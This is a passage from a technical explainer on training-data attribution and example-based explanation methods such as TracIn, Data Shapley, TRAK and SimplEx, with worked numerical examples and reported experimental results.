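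The ideal form also requires the queries to be known before training, and it assumes that each step uses a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic because training would be far too slow. In practice, TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training, and approximates each change in loss by a dot product:

Σ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ), over the checkpoints k,

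where ηₖ is the step size. All examples are now compared at the same parameters, so the order in which training used them no longer matters directly. The formula needs no stationary point and no matrix inversion, but it does need gradients for every training example at every checkpoint.

Leaving out the Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the Hessian has curvatures of 10 and 0.1 along the two axes. The dot products are 2 and 1, so with one checkpoint and a step size of 1, TracIn ranks the first example higher. Influence functions divide by the curvatures, which gives 0.2 and 10 (omitting the factor 1/n), so the second example scores fifty times as high. Both rankings are correct, because the methods measure different things. A small training step on the first example lowers the query's loss more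 than a step on the second, but removing the first example would barely move the minimum because the training loss curves steeply in that direction.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. In a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the loss flattens out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists reliance on selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy. Outliers with very large gradients also receive scores that are too high, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions. Before illustrating TracIn on text and photographs, Garima and colleagues removed the misclassified training examples, which would otherwise have appeared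 near the top for many queries.

### Averaging over smaller training sets

Garima and colleagues also object to leave-one-out retraining itself. If a data set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the two together matter a great deal. For example, if a model gets a perfect score of 1 with either copy or both, and 0 with neither, leave-one-out retraining gives each copy a score of 0.

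Data Shapley, from Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, gives each copy one half. It averages the improvement that an example brings when it joins training sets of every possible size, just as SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be added. If V(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S, the value of example i is

(1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|), over all subsets S that do not contain i.

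Whichever copy is added first brings an improvement of 1, and the other brings none. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½.

Ghorbani and Zou argue that a fair valuation must meet three conditions. An example that never changes performance should get zero, two examples that always make the same difference should get the same value, and if performance is a sum of several scores, an example's value should be the sum of its values for those scores. Leave-one-out scores also meet these conditions, but only the Shapley value meets them while also making the values sum to the total performance. The leave-one-out scores of 0 and 0 violate that additional requirement.

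The values usually concern a model's performance on a whole test set rather than a single prediction, although V can also be the negative loss on one query. The values can also apply to entire sources of data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the contributions of 22 British health centres to a model that predicts colon cancer, and one centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but healthy and diagnosed patients in the Nottingham data did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this mismatch explains the negative value.

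Exact calculation is infeasible for all but tiny data sets, since with 1,000 patients there are 2⁹⁹⁹ subsets to consider for each one. Ghorbani and Zou instead draw random orders, add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop once performance is close to that of the full data set. This still takes a lot of retraining, and the values also depend on which other examples are in the data set. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this dependence a fundamental limitation. The paper analyses a successor that averages over data sets drawn from the same distribution, which Ghorbani, Kim and Zou proposed in 2020, and works out how to compute it efficiently.

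A more basic problem is that a single number per example cannot record which examples duplicate each other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, describe three clients who supply data to a model that must handle three kinds of case, A, B and C. If each client holds a different kind, any two clients together give a performance of 2/3. If instead clients 1 and 2 both hold A and B, and client 3 holds C, clients 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 give a perfect score. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both situations, so the values don't help in choosing two of them. Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the performance function V, no rule based on Shapley values alone can be guaranteed to compare two data sets better than guessing. They also show that the values do select the best data when a data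 set mixes clean and bad examples and swapping a bad one for a clean one never lowers performance.

### Predicting the output from the make-up of the training set

Retraining on many subsets also makes it possible to learn the relationship between the training set and the output directly. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each query, they then fitted a linear regression that predicts the output using only the list of images in the half:

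predicted output = w₀ + Σ wᵢ, over the images i in the subset.

The weight wᵢ is the score of image i. The output here is the network's margin, the amount by which its score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. A penalty in the regression sets many of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few images.

Datamodels work surprisingly well, given that the networks are far from linear. On new random halves of the training set, their predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, when those margins were averaged over 100 networks trained on each half. The averaging matters because networks trained on the same images from different random starting points can behave differently. A datamodel therefore describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and it may be wrong about the particular network someone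 wants to explain.

The weights also depend on subset size. For the two identical examples above, a regression on random halves of the data gives each copy a weight of ½, because the other copy is missing half the time. With subsets containing 75% of the data, the weight falls to ¼, and it approaches the leave-one-out score of 0 as the subsets grow toward the full data set.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 of their small networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, so training all 300,000 would take about a week at that rate. The same networks can be reused for every query, but training that many large language models is infeasible.

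TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), approximates datamodels with far fewer trained networks. It proceeds in five steps.

1. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The network then becomes a logistic regression in which the inputs are the gradients of its output.
2. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand while approximately preserving dot products.
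3. It applies a simplified form of the Newton step for logistic regression. If φ stands for a shortened gradient, Φ for the matrix of all the training examples' shortened gradients and pᵢ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i, the score is φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ).
4. It averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset.
5. It sets small scores to zero and moves the others towards zero.

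The Newton step normally divides by one minus the leverage, but Park and colleagues dropped this division because it made little difference in their experiments. They note that without it, step 3 is an influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. TRAK thus keeps the curvature that TracIn leaves out, but in a much smaller space.

Park and colleagues compared methods by training networks on random halves of the data, adding up the scores of the examples in each half, and measuring how well these sums predicted the ranking of the networks' actual outputs. They call this rank correlation the linear datamodeling score. TRAK scored close to datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It still depends on the linear approximation. Its averaging is also designed for networks from several training runs, although checkpoints from a single run can replace them.

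### Error times similarity

In 2023, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, showed that several of these methods have a common form:

score of zᵢ for q = αᵢ × K(xᵢ, q).

The weight αᵢ depends only on the training example, while K measures the similarity between the example and the query. In representer points, K is the dot product of their latent representations. In influence functions, it is the dot product of the output's gradients with the inverse Hessian in between. TracIn sums one gradient dot product per checkpoint. Data Shapley is not in this family because it values examples by their effect on overall performance.

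Tsai and colleagues prove that only scores of this form satisfy a set of five axioms. This result is weaker support for such scores than it may appear. Two of the axioms are there mainly to make K mathematically well behaved. Another requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other. That is reasonable for removing an example but not for changing its label, as the case of a point exactly on the fitted line showed.

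In the common form, αᵢ usually depends on the model's error, so the same badly fitted examples can dominate the lists for many different queries. This problem occurred with both representer points and TracIn.

Tsai and colleagues also tested the methods on small networks with two image and two text data sets. For each query, they removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those with the most negative scores, then retrained the network and measured how much the output for the query rose. Their own variant takes the gradients from the final model but adds up each example's errors over the whole training run.

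| Method | Weight αᵢ | Similarity K | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | error after refitting | latent representations | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | final error | gradients and inverse Hessian | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | error at each checkpoint | gradients at each checkpoint | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
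| Tsai and colleagues' variant | errors summed over training | final gradients | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | – | – | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Tsai and colleagues computed influence functions for the text networks from the last layer only, so the low figures on text are not evidence against the inverse Hessian. Representer points, which always use only the last layer, also did poorly on text. The gain from summing errors over training is more informative, because summed errors beat final errors on all four data sets when both were used with the same final gradients. By the end of training, most errors are tiny and carry little information about what the model learned from each example.

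### Scoring examples by the uncertainty they remove

A method from April 2026 leaves the error out altogether. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much less certain the model's output for the query would be without them. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a normal distribution depends only on the variance, so the score is

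½ ln(variance without the set / variance with all the data).

An ordinary network gives a single output with no variance. To get a variance, Tailor and colleagues linearise the network, as in the first step of TRAK, and treat the result as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every output a normal distribution.

In the three-point example, suppose the slope has a variance of 1 before any data and each outcome has a noise variance of 1. With all three points, the slope's variance is 1/15. Removing (3, 6) raises it to 1/6, which gives a score of ½ ln(15/6) = 0.46. The scores of (2, 2) and (1, 1) are 0.16 and 0.03. The scores would be the same if the outcome of 6 were 600, because the variance depends only on the inputs. Mislabelled examples and outliers therefore do not get high scores just because the model fits them badly.

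A set's score is also not the sum of its members' scores. If two examples are identical, removing one adds little uncertainty, while removing both may add a lot. Finding the best set is not feasible, so Tailor and colleagues build a set one example at a time. Their faster variants choose the examples that would most reduce uncertainty if the model learned only from the set. Once the set contains one copy of an example, a second copy reduces uncertainty less. This addresses Nematov and colleagues' objection about the four nearly identical spam messages. The work required is similar to TRAK's for a single network: one pass through the training data to compute and store shortened gradients, then a search for each query.

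Tailor and colleagues tested the method by planting a small pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changing their labels, which taught the network to misclassify any image with the pattern. For each misclassified query, the method placed all 50 of the planted images responsible at the top of its ranking. TRAK found 1% of them, no better than chance, and influence functions with an approximate Hessian found 6%. But simple similarity of latent representations found 98.5%, so the test does not show that the new theory is necessary. The methods that failed all multiply by the training example's remaining error, which the successful methods ignore. This may explain the gap, although the experiment did not isolate it.

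The differences were much smaller in a test that removed training examples to make the network misclassify a query after retraining. TRAK came very close to the new method on CIFAR-10, and influence functions did better on a text task when few examples were removed.

Because the score ignores the labels and is never negative, it cannot distinguish an example that supports a prediction from one that works against it, or reveal that a label is wrong. It also depends on the assumed noise variance, which Tailor and colleagues had to tune on separate data over a range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶.

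## How does SimplEx explain a prediction through chosen examples?

In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, comparing latent representations was enough to find almost all of the planted images. This comparison doesn't require a loss, gradients or a record of the training run. SimplEx also uses latent representations, but it looks for a mixture of examples that reproduces the query's representation instead of listing the examples nearest to the query. It corrects some faults of earlier, simpler methods but shares others.

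### Nearest neighbours

The most direct way to explain a prediction by resemblance is to list the training examples nearest to the query in latent space. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for neighbours at every layer of a network and also used the neighbours' labels to make the prediction. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the training examples through the trained network and store the output of every layer.
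2. For a new query, find the 75 training examples at each layer whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so their lengths do not matter.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have some other label.
4. Compute the same count for several hundred held-out examples and their true labels, and find the share of them whose count is at least as high as the query's.

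Suppose three layers supply 225 neighbours, and 40 of them have a label other than "7". If 60 of 750 held-out images have a count of 40 or more, the share for "7" is 8%. The method predicts the label with the highest share, and Papernot and McDaniel call that share the prediction's credibility.

On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Credibility was more informative than the network's own probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. For distorted images and images of classes missing from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's probabilities were between 20% and 50%.

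This classifier predicts from the labels of the query's neighbours, so those neighbours explain its predictions. An ordinary network does not use neighbours to compute its output, so a list of them shows only how the network represents the query.

The list also depends on the measure of similarity. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested 14 measures against three criteria that they regard as minimal requirements. The first test ranks the training examples by similarity to a query, once with the trained network and once with a network that has random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the measure ignores what the network has learned. In the second test, the most similar training example must belong to the class that the network predicts for the query. The third test merges the original classes at random into two large ones and trains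 the network on those. The most similar example must still come from the query's original class. If cats and frogs are merged into one class, for example, the most similar example to a cat must be another cat.

The tests covered six data sets of images, text and tables, with 500 queries in each of ten repetitions. The last two columns give average success rates.

| Measure | Passed the random-network test | Same class | Same original class |
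|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | no | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance between last-layer representations | yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | yes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Dot product of last-layer representations | no | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cosine of all layers' representations | no | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Influence function | yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | yes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
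| Cosine of loss gradients | yes | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Dot products did badly because they increase with vector length. If the query's vector has length 1, a training example with an identical vector scores 1. An example whose vector is ten times as long and points in a very different direction (a cosine of 0.2) scores 2. On CIFAR-10, a few training images with very large gradients ranked first for queries from many classes. Influence scores tend to do the same because they are also dot products.

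Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, but its near-perfect score in the second test is less impressive than it looks because the loss gradient of a training example already contains that example's label. In logistic regression, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two error vectors (the predicted probabilities minus the true label). The second factor is never negative when the examples share a label and is often negative when they do not. The cosine of last-layer representations, which do not directly contain the training label, still found the right class 89% of the time.

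The low figures for influence functions measure plausibility and are weak evidence about accuracy, because the definition of influence does not require the most helpful example to share the query's class. Still, users who want to see similar cases cannot rely on influence functions to provide them.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A list of neighbours has to be compiled for every query, whereas prototypes are a fixed set of typical examples that stand for a whole data set. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone give people too simple a picture. Their method, MMD-critic, adds "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

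Jitkrittum (2017) sets out the mathematics in slides with the same title. The method needs a function k that gives the similarity of any two examples. For a set S of m prototypes from n examples, it maximises

(2/(nm)) Σ k(example, prototype) − (1/m²) Σ k(prototype, prototype).

The first sum runs over all pairs of an example and a prototype, and rewards prototypes that resemble many examples. The second runs over all pairs of prototypes and penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The program adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the total most. Under certain conditions on k, this procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best attainable total.

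To find criticisms, the program computes each example's average similarity to the whole data set and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive or negative difference means that the prototypes represent that region of the data too little or too much. Another term keeps the criticisms different from one another. For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes.

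In a pilot study, four men assigned pictures of animals to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen pictures. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

MMD-critic describes a data set but does not explain why a model made a particular prediction. Prototypes can explain a prediction only if the model uses them to make it.

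### Networks that classify by prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built such a network, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. Its first layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of latent vectors, each of which represents one patch of the image. The network also has ten prototypes for each species, and every prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. If d is the distance between a prototype and a patch, their similarity is

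log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the value finite when d is zero. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the grid, and a weighted sum of these values gives the score for each species. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that bird's head reached 3.954, while the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow reached 1.447.

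During training, additional terms in the loss pull patches towards prototypes of their own species and push them away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same species, so a user can see the actual piece of a photograph with which the network compared the query. Chen and colleagues stress that the network uses these comparisons to classify, whereas most explanations come from a separate analysis of a finished model.

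This removes one source of error, but two patches can still be close in latent space without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), with two experiments on ProtoPNets trained on the same bird photographs.

In the first, they altered pixels in selected patches of correctly classified photographs by at most 8/255 of the full range, too little for people to notice. They chose the alterations to move the match with one prototype to a different part of the photograph. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had shown for the real head, and the classification stayed correct. This required deliberate manipulation, which, as is well known, can fool neural networks.

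The second experiment is more worrying for ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEG files and left the images of the other 100 unchanged. A similar difference in compression could arise by accident if the photographs came from two sources. Compressed test images of the affected species closely matched sensible-looking prototypes. When the researchers used the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same, the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had evidently learned to rely on traces of compression, but the explanations showed only parts of birds.

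Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototype networks. They found that altering the images during training made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy somewhat. They argue that people easily notice when a network mistakes a stomach for a head, but might not notice a comparable mistake in a medical scan.

A ProtoPNet usually displays only the few prototypes with the highest similarity, although all of them enter the weighted sum. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the top prototype does not justify the decision because less active ones also matter. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes how an attacker with full access to a trained network can make its prototypes uninformative by replacing them with patches from unrelated images.

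### Rebuilding the query from a corpus

ProtoPNet requires a special architecture, and its prototypes come from the training data. Crabbé and colleagues designed SimplEx to work with existing networks and a corpus of reference examples that the user selects.

SimplEx requires only that the step from the latent representation to the output be linear. Most regression networks meet this requirement. A classifier usually ends with a step called softmax, which converts the scores for each class into probabilities. SimplEx ignores this step and explains the scores.

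Write h for the query's latent representation and hᵢ for that of corpus example i. SimplEx approximates h by a mixture,

ĥ = Σ wᵢ hᵢ,

in which each weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Because the last step is linear, the output for the mixture is the same mixture of the corpus examples' outputs. If a patient's representation is 70% one earlier patient and 30% another, the network's score for the new patient is also 70% of one score plus 30% of the other. Mixing the inputs would not work in this way, because the earlier layers are not linear.

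A corpus might contain three examples with the latent representations A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). If the model's output is h₁ + 2h₂, the outputs for A, B and C are 0, 4 and 8. A query at (1, 2) is exactly 0.25 A + 0.25 B + 0.5 C, and applying the same weights to the outputs gives 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, which is the model's output for the query. Averaging the outputs of the two nearest examples, A and C, would give 4, as would averaging all three.

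The possible mixtures fill the triangle with corners A, B and C, which is called the convex hull of the corpus. The query's representation, (4, 4), lies outside it. The nearest mixture is (2, 2), halfway between B and C, and its output is 6, while the network's output for the query is 12. The distance between the query's representation and the nearest mixture is called the corpus residual, which here is √8, or about 2.83.

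The residual limits how far the output can be wrong:

error in output ≤ ‖l‖ × residual,

where ‖l‖ is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector. For h₁ + 2h₂ this factor is √5, or about 2.24. The third query in the table shows that the limit works in one direction only.

| Query | Weights on A, B, C | Mixture | Residual | Limit on error | Output of mixture | Output of network |
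|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 4) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 6.32 | 6 | 12 |
| (6, −1) | 0, 1, 0 | (4, 0) | 2.24 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A residual of zero guarantees the right output, but the output can also be right when the residual is large, because the query may differ from the corpus in a direction that does not affect the output. A large residual is still a useful warning that the chosen examples do not account for how the network represents the query. A plain list of neighbours includes no such warning unless someone sets a maximum distance.

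SimplEx finds the weights by minimising the squared distance between h and the mixture. It gives each corpus example an unrestricted number, initially zero, and uses softmax to convert these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. In the example, the weights start equal, which puts the mixture at (1.33, 1.33). Adam, a common form of gradient descent, then adjusts the numbers. A user who wants at most K examples in the explanation can add a penalty that pushes all but the K largest weights towards zero. The corpus examples need no labels, and the calculation neither uses nor changes the network's parameters.

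### Scoring the features of corpus examples

A doctor who learns that a new patient is "50% patient C" may want to know which of patient C's features matter. To show this, Crabbé and colleagues use Integrated Jacobians, which extend Integrated Gradients from the model's output to its latent representation.

The method starts from a baseline input with latent representation h⁰. For digits, the baseline is a black image, and for patients it is a patient with average values. Since the weights add up to 1, an exact mixture can be rewritten as

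h − h⁰ = Σ wᵢ (hᵢ − h⁰).

Each corpus example accounts for part of the shift from the baseline to the query. To divide this part among the example's features, SimplEx follows a straight line from the baseline input to the corpus example and measures how fast the latent representation changes with each feature along the way. The Integrated Jacobian of feature j is the average of this rate, multiplied by the feature's value in the example minus its value in the baseline. It is a vector because one feature can change many latent values.

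To get a single number, SimplEx projects the vector onto the total shift:

pᵢⱼ = (Integrated Jacobian of feature j in example i) · (h − h⁰) / ‖h − h⁰‖².

The number is positive if the feature moves the representation towards the query's and negative if the feature moves it in the opposite direction. If each number is multiplied by its example's weight wᵢ, the products add up to 1 over all features of all corpus examples.

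In the three-example corpus, suppose the inputs have two features, and the network computes h₁ as the first feature minus the second and h₂ as twice the second. Then A has the features (0, 0), B has (4, 0), C has (2, 2), and the query, whose representation is (1, 2), has (2, 1). With A as the baseline, raising C's first feature from 0 to 2 moves the representation by (2, 0), and raising its second moves it by (−2, 4). Projected onto the query's shift from the baseline, (1, 2), these moves are 0.4 and 1.2 times the length of that shift. Multiplying by C's weight of 0.5 gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.6. B's first feature contributes another 0.2, and its second contributes nothing. The second feature of C therefore accounts for 60% of the shift.

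These scores are for the corpus examples' features, whereas ordinary feature attribution would score the query's own feature values, 2 and 1. The two kinds of score are therefore not interchangeable. Like Integrated Gradients, these scores depend on the choice of baseline. Passing a corpus example's Integrated Jacobian through the output layer gives its Integrated Gradient, but the Jacobian cannot in general be recovered from the Integrated Gradient, because the output layer discards information.

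Crabbé and colleagues tested the scores with 500 images of handwritten digits as the corpus and 100 queries. They blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in every corpus image and measured how much the residual grew. It grew more with Integrated Jacobians than with Integrated Gradients when they removed only a few pixels, but the two methods were equivalent when they removed many. The test somewhat favours Integrated Jacobians because it measures damage to the latent representation, while Integrated Gradients attribute only the output.

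### How well the mixtures work

The main experiment tested whether a small number of corpus examples can reproduce the representations of new examples. Crabbé and colleagues used two networks, both with latent representations of 50 values. The first, trained on 35,700 American patients, predicted death from prostate cancer and was right for 85–86% of the test patients. The second classified handwritten digits with 94–96% accuracy. The corpus was a random sample of the training data, with 100 patients for the first network and 1,000 digits for the second.

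R² measured the accuracy of the reconstructions, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than using the average for every query. SimplEx scored close to 1 for both the representations and the outputs, and it stopped improving after about five corpus examples. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, and its accuracy rose with the first few neighbours and then fell, because each added neighbour gets a share of the average even if it is irrelevant.

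SimplEx unsurprisingly did better than these averages, because an average of neighbours is itself a mixture of corpus examples, and SimplEx searches for the mixture with the smallest error. It is more interesting that five examples were enough, since an exact mixture in 50 dimensions can require up to 51. But classifiers tend to gather examples of the same class in one region of latent space. This may have made the task easier, and finding the right region is enough to raise R².

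Crabbé and colleagues also tried representer points, which gave an R² of −7.2 for the digits and about −66 million for the patients. These figures do not count against representer points as originally proposed, because Crabbé and colleagues applied the formula to only a small random part of the training set, and their networks had probably not reached a stationary point. The formula also divides by λ, which was 0.1 for the digits and 0.00001 for the patients. The smaller λ probably explains why the R² for the patients is so extreme.

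In a separate experiment, Crabbé and colleagues used influence scores as mixture weights. For each query, they computed the influence score of every digit in the corpus, kept the K most helpful digits and scaled their scores to add up to 1. The resulting mixtures reconstructed the latent representation much less well than SimplEx did. This would be expected, because an influence score depends on the network's error on the training example, while a mixture weight depends only on where the example lies in latent space. The experiment confirms that the two numbers measure different things, but it does not test whether the influence scores were accurate.

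To test the residual, Crabbé and colleagues applied a network trained on American patients to 100 British and 100 American ones, using an American corpus. The British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. Sorting all 200 by residual ranked the British patients higher than sorting by the error of the nearest-neighbour averages did. No method separated the groups completely, because some American patients resembled British ones.

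SimplEx was again best at picking out artificial time series with an unfamiliar oscillation. But for a network trained on digits and tested on 100 handwritten letters and 100 digits, nearest neighbours detected the letters about as well as SimplEx.

Crabbé and colleagues then looked at two British patients for whom the network had made wrong predictions. They imagined an American and a British doctor, each with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country whose outcomes they knew. For the first patient, the network had also been wrong about most of the people in the mixtures from both corpora, so both doctors would have had reason for doubt. For the second, the American mixture contained very similar patients with correct predictions, while the most important patient in the British mixture had a wrong one, so only the British doctor would have been suspicious.

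These cases show how SimplEx could help, but they are only two selected errors, so they do not show how often it would raise doubts about correct predictions or miss wrong ones. Crabbé and colleagues also surveyed ten clinicians, but warn that their cancer models are illustrations and not fit for medical use, partly because the two data sets recorded tumour grades inconsistently.

### How much a weight can establish

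Several mixtures may reproduce a query equally well. If a fourth example, D = (0, 2), is added to the corpus of A, B and C, the query at (1, 2) is still 0.25 A + 0.25 B + 0.5 C, but it is also 0.25 B + 0.25 C + 0.5 D. Both mixtures have a residual of zero and an output of 5, but A makes up a quarter of the first explanation and is absent from the second.

Crabbé and colleagues prove that each mixture has unique weights if the corpus representations are affinely independent, which rules out examples like D that are weighted combinations of the others. A corpus that meets this condition can have at most one more example than there are latent values. With 50 latent values, the limit is 51, and the corpora in the experiments had at least 100. A low weight therefore doesn't show that an example is irrelevant, because the example may duplicate others that the optimiser happened to give more weight.

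The choice of corpus matters at least as much, as the second British patient shows. Being able to choose the corpus is useful when the training data are secret, but an unsuitable corpus can make a bad prediction look well supported. A small residual does not rule this out, because it shows only that the corpus can reproduce the network's representation, which may itself omit an important difference between British and American patients. Crabbé and colleagues leave a rigorous way of selecting the best corpus to future work.

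A large weight does not show that an example caused the prediction. SimplEx uses only the finished network, so a patient gets the same weight whether or not the network was trained on that patient's record.

Hoffmann and colleagues' findings on ProtoPNets are a further reason for caution. SimplEx also relies on distances between latent representations, so it too could relate two images because of compression traces that a person would never notice. Integrated Jacobians might reveal such traces if they are confined to a few pixels, but probably not if they are spread over the entire image.

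### Explanation by reconstruction after SimplEx

Crabbé and van der Schaar, two of SimplEx's creators, extended example-based explanation to networks trained without labels in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022). One such network is the autoencoder, which is trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. After training, people often keep only the encoder, which does the compressing. SimplEx and nearest neighbours need no changes for this because they use only the encoder's output. Influence functions and TracIn need a loss, which also involves the discarded part, so Crabbé and van der Schaar restrict the gradients to the encoder's parameters. They see no obvious way to extend influence functions or TracIn to networks that learn by comparing pairs of inputs and have no loss for a single example.

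A test of the methods on digits, heartbeat recordings and CIFAR-10 photographs compared the labels of 1,000 queries with those of their highest- and lowest-scoring training examples. For every method, the highest-scoring examples shared the query's label more often than the lowest-scoring ones. Methods based on representations usually did better than those based on a loss, but like Hanawa and colleagues' tests, this one favors methods that find similar examples over methods that find influential ones.

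They also compared four encoders for handwritten digits, three from autoencoders with different tasks and one from a classifier. Feature scores for the same image correlated at 0.31 to 0.44 between encoders. Example scores, computed from nearest neighbours, correlated at only 0.06 to 0.12. Networks trained for different purposes evidently relate the same image to different examples. But part of the gap may be due to the scoring. All but a few training examples get a score of zero, so the correlation is low unless two encoders select exactly the same neighbours.

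The accompanying software library, lfxai, offers SimplEx, nearest neighbours, influence functions and TracIn through one interface. The interface takes the reference examples from the training data, although SimplEx does not require this.

*Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods* (2024) also rebuilds an input from examples, but it mixes the inputs themselves. It uses extreme points of the training data, such as the corners of the smallest polygon that encloses the data. The model's output for a mixture of inputs is generally not the same mixture of their outputs, so the method generates many random mixtures and fits a simpler model, such as a linear regression, to learn how each point's weight affects the prediction.

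*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) reconstructs the gradient of the query's loss from the gradients of a few selected training examples. The reconstruction error measures how relevant the selection is as a whole. A score below 0 decibels means that the examples approximate the gradient worse than a vector of zeros would. A second document that nearly duplicates the first hardly improves the reconstruction, even if its influence score is high. This method is closer to training data attribution than SimplEx is, because the gradients show how each example would change the parameters. But like SimplEx, it measures how well a set of examples reproduces a vector, not how the model would behave if it had been trained without them.

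## What do example scores show that feature scores do not, and the reverse?

A feature score, an influence score and a SimplEx weight can explain the same prediction, but they depend on different things. Two models that make identical predictions can therefore have identical feature scores but different influence scores.

### One line from two data sets

Take the model y = θx again and fit it by least squares to each of these data sets:

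- A: (1, 2) and (2, 4)
- B: (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4)

The slope is Σxy / Σx², which is 10/5 for dataset A and 12/6 for dataset B, so both slopes are 2. Both models predict 6 at x = 3. With a reference point of 0, feature attribution gives x a score of 6 for both models, so you cannot tell from the score which dataset produced the line.

The influence scores differ between A and B. Both points in A lie exactly on the line, so removing either one leaves the slope at 2. In B, removing (1, 1) raises the slope to 2.2 and the prediction for the query from 6 to 6.6, while removing (1, 3) lowers the slope to 1.8 and the prediction to 5.4. The influence function estimates the changes in the prediction as 0.5 and −0.5 rather than 0.6 and −0.6, because each of the two points has a leverage of 1/6.

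The two points in A score zero because each is redundant as long as the other remains, even though the slope comes entirely from them.

If the reference point were the average input, which is 1.5 in A and 1.33 in B, the feature scores would be 3 and 3.33. They would differ only because the average inputs differ, and they would not show that two examples in B contradict each other.

SimplEx weights do not depend on the training outcomes either, except through the latent space. Suppose a network's latent representation of an input x is x itself, and the corpus contains 0 and 2. A query at x = 1 is then half of each example, whether the slope came from A or from B. Suppose another network represents x as the pair (x, x²), and its output layer doubles the first number and ignores the second. This network also computes 2x, so its feature scores are the same. However, the corpus examples now lie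 at (0, 0) and (2, 4) and the query at (1, 1), so the nearest mixture is 70% of the first example and 30% of the second.

| | Feature score | Influence score | SimplEx weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | a part of the query | a training example | a corpus example |
| What it depends on | the finished function, the query and the reference point | the training data, the loss, the trained parameters and the query | the latent representations of the query and the corpus |
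| Different training data, same parameters | no change | can change | no change |
| Same function, different latent space | no change | can change | can change |
| Different corpus | no change | no change | can change |

The first column assumes a fixed reference point and a method that satisfies implementation invariance.

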